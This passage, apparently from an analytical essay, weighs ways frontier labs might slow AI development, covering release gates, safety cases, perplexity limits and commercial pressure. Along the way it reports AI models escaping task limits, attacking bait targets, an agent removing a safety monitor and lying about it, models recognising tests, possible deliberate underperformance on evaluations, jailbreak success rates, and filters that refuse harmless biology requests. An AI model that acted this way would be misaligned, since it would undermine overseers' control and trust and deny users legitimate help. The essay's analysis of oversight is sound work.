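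It is harder to say whether the safeguards were good enough, because the framework gives no threshold for judging the refusal rate. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one request in 12. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the model in eight tries. OpenAI also had other safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

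Astra shows that a written threshold can make a company slow down while competitors carry on. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. It is unclear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, since OpenAI was rebuilding its research environments after the Hugging Face attack anyway. OpenAI would probably have delayed much of the work even if Astra had scored far below the threshold.

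### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests in which the model reportedly did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks. In its November account, OpenAI cites the model as an example of "pacing the development and release" of its systems.

The cancellation slowed the release much more than the development. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the product of pretraining before RL and other refinements, for further training. The company therefore lost some revenue and the RL work that had gone wrong, but not the base model, which was the most expensive part. The perplexity data OpenAI published in November also include a GPT-6.2, and Mowshowitz notes a further gap between that model and the next internal one.

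This was arguably the right way to use a release gate. As far as anyone has reported, the base model had not caused the trouble, and training it again with better methods might produce a model that stays within its limits. Customers never got GPT-6.1 Astra, but the decision probably set back one line of OpenAI's research by weeks or months.

### Safety cases before large training runs

A lab can use a threshold to decide when to worry, but it needs something else to justify going ahead. Safety cases are an attempt to provide that justification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. The developer has to argue that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step, instead of reporting that its tests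 found nothing alarming.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training itself, proposing that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. This would require a check before the stage at which OpenAI's agents had done their damage, and it would apply to every such run, not only to models past a threshold.

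Such a case might begin with the claim that an agent in training cannot reach the internet. The lab would support it with the design of the sandbox and the results of attempts to break out. A second claim might be that if an agent gets out, monitors will detect it and stop the run. The evidence would include how often the monitors catch planted misbehaviour and how quickly the run shuts down. If either claim failed, the lab would have to repair the safeguard or find another argument before it continued.

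The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of OpenAI's suggestions. Developers should use versions of the model saved during training to attack their own sandboxes, store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and have an alarm that automatically pauses a run. They should also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested and set a level at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to make it look innocent.

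Most of these requirements respond to something that went wrong in 2026. In September, for example, staff took two and a half hours to stop a run, which is a good argument for the automatic pause. Responding to real failures makes the guidelines practical, but it also means they are strongest against failures that have already happened.

The guidelines cover only RL training, not pretraining or either kind of deployment. OpenAI also called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new abilities appear at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can base a safety case on known materials and decades of flights, while a lab starting a large RL run has to make one for a model that doesn't exist yet.

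By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing model releases. It did not say the requirements had blocked a training run. If a lab's own staff write, review and approve a safety case, the argument may be much better organised than before, but approval may be no harder to get.

### Limits based on perplexity

Most capability thresholds refer to a particular danger, such as hacking or biological weapons. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs also set a threshold for a general measure of how well a model predicts text, because they often discover new abilities only after they have built the model (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

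That measure is perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text of *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to this number. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions.

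OpenAI tested its models on text from its internal codebase that it had kept out of their training data. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the log-perplexities. The other two columns follow from the formula, using natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token (geometric mean) |
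|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began resolving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first perplexity limit that none of them will cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute cap because better algorithms also lower perplexity. A lab that learned to train the same model with half the chips would get no closer to a compute cap but would still reach the perplexity limit.

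He also admits four weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* sets out. Labs use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, especially in step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity, because some text is unpredictable. Near that floor, a small improvement in perplexity would correspond to a larger gain in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large jumps in intelligence.

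The third weakness looks the most damaging. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's data show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, including reasoning models. Perplexity has fallen sharply again since GPT-5.3, so a limit might restrict more now, but a lab that reached it could still use its chips for RL.

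Comparing labs is at least partly a technical problem. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.76, while another predicts the whole passage exactly as well but divides it into 130. The second model's log-perplexity is 0.76 × 100/130, or about 0.58, so it appears to be far past a limit of 0.70 although it is no better. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference, and several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not hard, but differences in training data would remain.

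Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, thinks a lab could easily raise its perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that this is harder than with most other measures unless the lab deliberately sabotages its score on a given text. If so, auditors could help by choosing the test text and keeping it secret. Stein-Perlman also objects that the lab's algorithms keep improving during the wait, a problem that applies to any limit on finished models. He prefers capping compute and delaying internal use.

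The proposal does not yet commit any lab to a limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed it, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. Publishing the scores may prove more useful than the limit itself, because perplexity can show that a lab's pretraining is speeding up before the public sees a new model. Cotra called perplexity a natural quantity to track under many schemes for pacing AI development.

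### When the tests stop working

A gate is only as reliable as the evaluation it depends on. Some tests stop being informative because models get everything right. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from a stronger successor. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. It built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. This was useful evidence, but 20 tasks can measure capability only coarsely. For the final determination, OpenAI also relied on experts who worked with the model against real systems. Expert assessments are slow and expensive to repeat for every new version.

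Models can also recognise that they are in a test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest hacking tasks in an environment surrounded by tempting targets, to see whether they would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Astra may be better aligned, or it may have recognised the targets as bait, and OpenAI's description doesn't settle which. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

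Even if a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested, a score of zero doesn't rule out misbehavior. If it misbehaves in none of *n* independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 clean tests, the rate could be 1%, which would mean 10,000 incidents in a million similar tasks. The Vanguard USA reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. The incident shows why a lab needs to monitor a model after it has passed its tests, although one incident doesn't refute the earlier results.

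Pachocki predicts that as perplexity falls, models will become more aware of evaluations and training, and the main current methods of checking their alignment will work less well. OpenAI's suggested blocking threshold for test recognition is sensible if the lab can measure recognition, which is easy only when a model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test.

The result also depends on which version of the system the lab scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's 56% was measured without its production safeguards, which OpenAI believes would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A release gate could reasonably test the model with its safeguards, but a training gate has to account for what happens when they fail or, as in July, are absent. If the rule doesn't specify which version counts, the lab can decide whether a model passes by choosing which score to use.

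### Two thresholds for automated research

Definitions matter most for the threshold most relevant to pacing, which marks when AI speeds up AI research too much. Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is attributable to AI. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a fivefold acceleration from one model generation to the next, sustained for several months.

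METR's estimate for Anthropic falls just short of the first line, which is at 2. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, or about 1.74 times (2^0.8) if the acceleration is divided multiplicatively. With METR's measured figure of 1.9, both methods give about 1.7. These figures are all under 2, but the gap is too small to mean much. Applying the 80% share to METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives an AI contribution between 1.4 and 2.4.

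The choice of baseline could also move the result across the threshold. Anthropic's staff were already using AI during METR's baseline period. If AI made research 20% faster then, the speed-up over research without any AI would be about 1.7 × 1.2, or just over 2. The word "sustained" leaves further room for judgement, because AI probably explained less of the acceleration in late 2025 than it did a year later. Anthropic updated the threshold in its August 2026 risk report. It may have had good reasons, but a lab that can revise a threshold as its measurements approach it has a good deal of freedom.

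By OpenAI's standard, the same lab would be far below the Critical threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold threshold comes too late, since about three years of progress could accumulate before it applied. The arithmetic is plausible, because seven months at five times the old speed would bring 35 months of progress. The essay also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement or "several months", and that self-improvement was the only category in the safety document for GPT-5.5 with no outside evaluators.

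Its alternative, which would be much clearer, is to halt when an independent body finds that a model's METR time horizon has passed two months. Two months of full-time work is roughly 330 hours, a little over four doublings from 16 hours. If horizons double every four months, a model at 16 hours would be about a year and a half from that threshold. But METR cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Someone would first have to build tests that take skilled people months, and have people complete them.

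Anthropic may already have decided to treat the threshold as crossed. In November 2026 it said it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that was the part on automated research, the company took the cautious view that an estimate slightly below 2 was close enough. But since the February rewrite, crossing the threshold does not by itself commit Anthropic to stop training.

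## How growth continues when only one lever is pulled

When a lab restricts one input to its research, its staff will usually turn to whichever remaining input is most useful, even if they aren't trying to get around the restriction. For example, a team whose training run moves from November to January has free time and probably spare chips, and its managers will use both for other work.

### The main substitute for each lever

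When a lab delays pretraining, the obvious substitutes are RL on its existing models and more small experiments. Chips can move between jobs quickly. When OpenAI restricted RL on Astra in August 2026, RL on other models absorbed most of the freed compute within a week. Outsiders may also find these substitutes harder to see than the original run, because a lab can split experiments into many smaller jobs. Scaling up pretraining, by contrast, takes huge amounts of compute and energy, which regulators can track (Caputo, 2025).

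When a lab caps compute, its researchers have more reason to look for methods that need fewer chips. Suppose capabilities work gets 5% of a lab's compute and an engineer finds a way to run the lab's models with half the compute. The same chips can then run twice as many research agents without the lab exceeding its cap. AI Futures Project counts such human-led efficiency gains among the biggest weaknesses of even a full pause on training.

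If the lab withholds its newest model from research, it can compensate by running more copies of an older one and putting more people on the work. This is much easier when the gap between the two models is small. Anthropic has been moving staff away from capabilities work while its 14-day wait applies, so the two measures reinforce each other.

An evaluation gate lets a lab do anything that stays below the threshold. The lab can train several specialised models instead of one general model that would cross the line, or keep improving the software around a model that has already passed. A dishonest lab could also train a model to do badly on the evaluation. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks, which should bring out the hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the lab's work for signs of such training.

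A lab can also weaken its own requirements. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for weakening a security requirement at the last minute, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed that level of security. He suspected, without proof, that the company had not been complying with the old version, and outsiders could rule this out only by trusting Anthropic. He added that other companies' security commitments were worse.

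### Gains that need no new model

Some improvements don't require a training run, so a lab can't prevent them by postponing one. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls them "non-model gains" and classifies them by what the lab or user adds to an existing model. Most of its authors work at Google DeepMind.

Inference gain comes from using more compute when the model runs. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and combine the best parts. With one such technique, the small model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A compute cap limits this gain if it covers the lab's own use of its models, but delaying training does not limit it.

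Systems gain comes from better tools, instructions and scaffolding. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. This work takes little compute compared with pretraining, so a compute cap barely affects it. Systems gain also weakens a rule that sets a minimum age for models used in research, because a nine-month-old model with this month's tools can do more than it could when it was new.

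Asset gain comes from giving a model something its developers and testers did not have. The paper's examples are mostly government assets, such as classified data or undisclosed software flaws, but a lab can get a similar benefit by acquiring new data. Goemans and colleagues cite a finding that specialised data sets can improve performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute. The improvement is likely to be limited to the subject of the data, so the finding doesn't mean that a lab can buy a data set instead of training its next model.

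The main objection is that the base model still limits what the additions can achieve, and some of the paper's own evidence supports this. Earlier models gained little from extra reasoning time until RL taught them to use it. Complex multi-agent systems also work better with a stronger base model. Non-model gains would therefore probably shrink during a delay of several years, but a lab could easily have enough untried tools and techniques to keep its engineers busy for six weeks.

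### Stockpiling

A slowdown can also store up progress for later. While a lab pauses training, it can use its models to write problems, attempt them and grade the answers, then train on this data when the pause ends. Its researchers can collect unused methods, and the chips it has already ordered keep arriving.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, explains why it could be dangerous to pause software progress while the world keeps building chips. The paper criticises an AI Futures Project plan for an international agreement that would do this from about 2030. Under the plan, compute would grow roughly 100-fold by 2033. The paper cites AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute would make a runaway research loop about five times as fast. By that estimate, if the agreement collapsed in 2033, the loop would run about 25 times as fast as it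 would have in 2030. Countries and companies could also start using the algorithms they had held back.

The same estimate gives much smaller numbers for a single lab. If the lab's chips increase fourfold in a year, a one-year slowdown would make the later loop about 2.6 times as fast (4 to the power 0.7). A six-week delay would make it 12% faster. Stockpiling is therefore a serious objection to a long restriction that might end suddenly, but a minor one to the delays of 2026. AI Futures Project also considers it less of a problem for domestic pacing, which would not last as long.

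A lab that pauses capabilities research while its compute grows can use the added compute for other work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab whose compute doubles every six months and whose research speed rises with the square root of the compute it uses. The lab normally gives half its compute to capabilities research. After waiting a year, it can follow its original research path with only an eighth of its compute, which frees three-eighths for safety or customers. If it goes back to half instead, its research restarts at twice the original speed.

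Gan's numerical example suggests that how a lab resumes after a pause affects the risk. It starts from AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance of losing control of AI at full speed. A one-year pause, with the research compute moved to safety, reduces this to 15% if the lab then keeps to its original pace. In another version, the pause begins six weeks later and the lab resumes with its full research share, which leaves the risk at 20%. The comparison is imperfect because the start dates differ. Both results also assume that safety research is as productive as AI Futures Project's judgements imply, which nobody has measured.

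### Compute minimums and a minimum model age

Which rule slows a lab most depends partly on the substitutes, and can change as models improve. AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to compare its minimum compute shares (70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research) with its rule that models assisting AI research must be at least nine months old.

The group assumed the compute minimums would begin when labs reach "Automated Coder", its term for AI that can fully automate software engineering. For progress without either rule, it used the median assumptions of one of two members.

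The age rule and the compute minimums both lengthened the period of rapid progress. The age rule allowed faster progress than the compute minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. This favours the age rule, because AI Futures Project values time gained late more than time gained early.

Compute minimums take away the same share of a lab's chips whatever its models can do, while an age rule takes away only the advantage of the newest models over older ones. In the rough calculations used earlier for these two levers, the compute minimums cut the lab's research speed by 59%, while the age rule cuts it by 30% when models improve slowly and 83% when they improve quickly. The age rule becomes the stricter of the two once the newest model makes research about 2.4 times as fast as a nine-month-old one does.

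The result is less certain at high capability levels, because AIs that do research also run on chips. If AI did all the research and ran on the restricted compute, the minimums would reduce the lab's speed by 83%, as much as the age rule does in the fast case.

The result also depends on the numbers in the two rules. In Gan's model, a lab would use up a year of its lead if it cut capabilities research to 7.7% of compute, or if it used only models at least 21 months old. AI Futures Project effectively allows 10%, counting the contribution from safety research, which is fairly close to 7.7%, but its minimum model age of nine months is less than half of 21. The age rule may therefore allow faster early progress partly because the group chose a lenient age. Gan's model takes its main targets from AI Futures Project, so it is not independent evidence about real labs, but it shows that the two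 example rules may not be equally strict.

The forecasting model has changed a good deal. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because of its assumption that AI would speed up research less before then. The strength of the age rule depends on that speed-up, so although the direction of the comparison is plausible, the size of the effect could easily change with the next revision.

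### How strongly compute limits research

Better evidence on whether labs can replace compute with labour would help settle the comparison. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as the relative prices changed. An elasticity above 1 means compute and labour can replace each other fairly easily, while one below 1 means the scarcer of the two holds research back.

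The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. Measured with raw compute, the elasticity is 2.58, so researchers can readily make up for missing chips. Adjusted for the extra compute that experiments near the frontier need as models grow, it is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they can't. A compute cap would therefore slow growth much less if the first estimate is right than if the second is.

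The data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two-thirds. With that weight, a lab that halved its compute would still progress at 63% of its previous pace, compared with 71% if compute and labour mattered equally. The paper also proposes testing this directly by assigning researchers compute budgets at random, which a lab could do with its own teams.

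*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people only if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% since the launch of coding agents. If that is right, a lab that froze both its compute and its staff would not see its progress accelerate for long. But the estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the figure appears to be rising.

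### The levers compared

The entries below assume that a lab uses each lever alone.

| Lever | What it slows | When it takes effect | How easily the lab can reverse it | Main leak | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less compute and fewer staff | Experiments, training and research agents | Within days for chips, later for staff | Easily for chips, more slowly for staff | More efficient methods | Slower research, partly offset by sales to customers |
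| Later training runs | The next model and work that depends on it | On the date the run would have started | Easily | RL and experiments on existing models | A later launch, or little if the run was not ready |
| Older models for research | AI help with research | At once, but weakly until models improve quickly | At once | More copies of older models, with better tools | Very little for a 14-day wait now, much more in a fast loop |
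| Evaluation gates | Whichever step the gate blocks | When a model may have reached the threshold | Easily if the lab judges its own safeguards | Work just below the threshold | Testing time, or a long delay if the model fails |

### Combinations that cover the leaks

Delaying pretraining slows capability growth more when the lab sets a fixed cap on compute for RL and experiments, because the freed chips then have to go to customers or safety work. The lab also needs to limit the size of the postponed run, or it can make up much of the lost growth with newer chips and methods.

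A compute cap and a minimum model age also complement each other. The cap has most of its effect early and limits how many copies of an older model the lab can run, while the age rule becomes stricter as models improve faster. AI Futures Project nevertheless recommends choosing either its full compute minimums or the age rule, although it would allow the age rule alongside a minimum for safety research. By the rough calculations above, using both in full would leave a lab with about 29% of its research speed even while models were improving slowly. A lab could instead combine milder versions.

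Gates need to test the whole system, including its tools and the longest reasoning the lab can run. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing models again when new techniques appear, which would catch a model that passed in March but became much more capable by June.

To address unforeseen leaks, AI Futures Project would measure the capabilities of internal models and tighten the compute minimums if progress was too fast, whichever input caused it. To deal with stockpiling, a lab could commit in advance to restarting gradually, as in Gan's example, with the spare compute going to safety.

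Anthropic's November 2026 measures combine a delayed pretraining run, a short wait before internal use, and staff transfers. As reported, they do not cap compute for RL and smaller experiments, where a lab that has postponed pretraining would be most likely to make up the lost progress.

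## Commercial pressure on a lab that slows down

A lab that slows down bears the commercial losses alone, but its rivals share the benefit of lower risk. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A lab that avoids such an incident therefore also protects its competitors.

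### A two-lab example

Suppose two labs can each slow down or continue at full speed. Slowing down costs a lab 3 units, which represent lost revenue and market share. It also lowers the risk of a disaster, and that reduction is worth 2 units to each lab.

If only one lab slows, it gains 2 and loses 3, ending at −1, while its rival gains 2 and loses nothing. If both slow, each gains 4 (2 from its own restraint and 2 from the other's) and loses 3, ending at 1. If neither slows, both stay at 0. The table shows the result for one of the labs.

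| The lab's choice | If the rival slows | If the rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 0 |
| Slow down | 1 | −1 |
| Slow down, with a private benefit of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without the private benefit, a lab does better by 1 if it continues, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore continue and get 0, although each would get 1 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies that term to the American labs.

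But slowing may also bring a lab benefits that its rival doesn't share, such as recruits who prefer a careful employer, customers who trust it more, or fewer incidents of its own. Without these private benefits, the lab loses 1 more by slowing than it gains from lower risk. If they are worth more than 1, slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does. For example, private benefits worth 1.5 make slowing better by 0.5.

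Some of the private benefit may come at the rival's expense. If 1 of the 1.5 comes from gaining researchers who would leave a faster lab for a slower one, nobody moves when both labs slow, and each lab gets 1.5 instead of 2.5. Slowing is still better by 0.5, because a lab that continued alone would lose those researchers and get only 1.

The cost of slowing may also depend on what the rival does. A lab that falls behind loses customers mostly because another lab has a better model, so slowing should cost less if everyone does it. Suppose slowing costs a lab 3 if it slows alone but 1 if both slow, and there is no private benefit. Two labs that slow together then get 3 each, while a lab that continues as its rival slows gets 2. Each lab therefore wants to slow if it expects the other to slow, and to continue otherwise. Anthropic's position that it would expect to slow if other frontier developers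 verifiably did so makes sense under these payoffs. In the original example, a purely self-interested lab would continue even if its rival slowed.

### Published models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

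If two teams can see each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the most safety it can afford is

*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose more, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance of disaster is 80%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about everyone's capabilities.

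The model has one winner and no customers, whereas real labs earn money throughout the race and can recover after falling behind. But a lead probably affects real labs in the same way. A lab that is only slightly ahead can't be very cautious without risking its lead, and the less it minds a rival winning, the more of that risk it can accept.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the capability gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. The model has four possible outcomes. Both players may pause, or both may race. In the third, both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the one behind races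 to catch up.

A lab that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Slowing down does little to make a lab's competitors more afraid, though the lab can tell them what went wrong in its own tests. The range of agreements that labs would accept also narrows as the winner's advantage grows. This is a problem because many people in the industry believe that the first company to automate AI research will win everything.

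### What slowing costs

According to Epoch AI, models stay at the top of its index for a median of about seven weeks, so a lab that releases a model six weeks late could miss most of its time in first place.

Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that its revenue depends on new models. Anthropic also described a steady stream of overlapping releases as a natural part of being at the frontier. Its customers can leave easily. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

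The third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how a weaker model affects a lab's revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its own standards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slower growth largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's in practical use. It also mentions possible seasonal effects, so the quarter doesn't isolate the effect of a weaker model. Even if Mowshowitz is right, a lab with the second-best model for a few months can still grow by almost half in a quarter.

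A lab also has to pay for its chips whether or not it trains on them. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed around $450 billion of cloud agreements, most of them non-cancellable, and thezvi puts the total in the final version at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay one supplier, Elon Musk's competing AI company SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, six weeks of capacity costs about $4.3 billion.

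A lab can offset much of the cost of a training delay by using the freed compute to serve customers. At Anthropic's 2025 gross margin of 40%, each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in about $1.67 in revenue. If Anthropic could sell the SpaceXAI capacity on the same terms, six weeks of it would bring in around $7 billion. This assumes that customers would buy that much more use of existing models at the same price, which becomes less likely as rivals release better models. Sales can therefore offset the cost of a short delay more easily than that of a long one.

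Anthropic's public shareholders cannot order it to speed up. They have "zero voice" in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and a single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. But shareholders can sell, and a lower share price makes raising money more expensive. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $107 billion when it listed in November. That is less than a third of its compute commitments, so it needs much higher revenue or more money from investors.

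Investors in Anthropic also paid a price based on rapid growth. Dagens PS reports that the valuation they hoped for rested on a forecast of $190–200 billion in revenue for 2028. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was $35 billion. The company has enough cash to cover a six-week delay, but a year in second place would put that forecast in doubt.

### The prospectus and the share price

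In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect its weights. It warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches quotes a further warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and treats the delay as the same one Amodei wrote about in November.

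These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic expects restraint to be expensive, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, makes this point in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The statement that training had been postponed is more informative, because a company can face legal action for making a false statement.

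The strategy in the prospectus is harder to reconcile with slowing down. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other labs do not, but wants any further pacing to apply to the whole industry. The delay and the 14-day wait go somewhat beyond that. Still, investors have bought shares in a company whose business plan depends on the feedback loop it says it wants to slow.

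Investors did not seem to think the six-week delay announced in November would do serious damage. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, at $106.45, WPXI reports.

But the rise is weak evidence of what they thought of the delay, which had been public for five weeks. MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. That buying makes the rise hard to interpret, though forced buying doesn't guarantee a higher price. SpaceX's shares fell almost 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

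Anthropic's share price was volatile anyway. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives an opening price of $111.50 on 19 November, a low of $73.85 six days later, and a close of $121.04 on 3 December, so the rise on 30 November came during a recovery. The size of the rise is another reason to doubt that the delay caused it. The issue price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the $14.57 rise per share added roughly $260 billion, more than 30 times what Anthropic would earn in six weeks at its third-quarter rate.

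### What slowing brings in

A lab that slows down probably benefits mainly through its staff. Axios reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that the labs had to coordinate to survive it.

The letter shows that a lab can slow down and keep the support of much of its staff. But the signatories also accept that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone, and they did not promise to leave companies that don't slow down. OpenAI's leadership did not oppose the letter, since Sam Altman said the company had helped shape its wording.

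Staff departures are better evidence. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in the months around its August pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Nobody can check this judgement directly, but it is more plausible for safety researchers than for people whose careers depend on training the best model, some of whom might leave a slow lab for a faster one.

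It is less clear that restraint attracts customers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as having all disclosed by late September 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. No leading American lab could therefore advertise a clean record. Safeguards can also put customers off. In a defence of Anthropic that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei writes that the company's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise how much more permissive their own models are.

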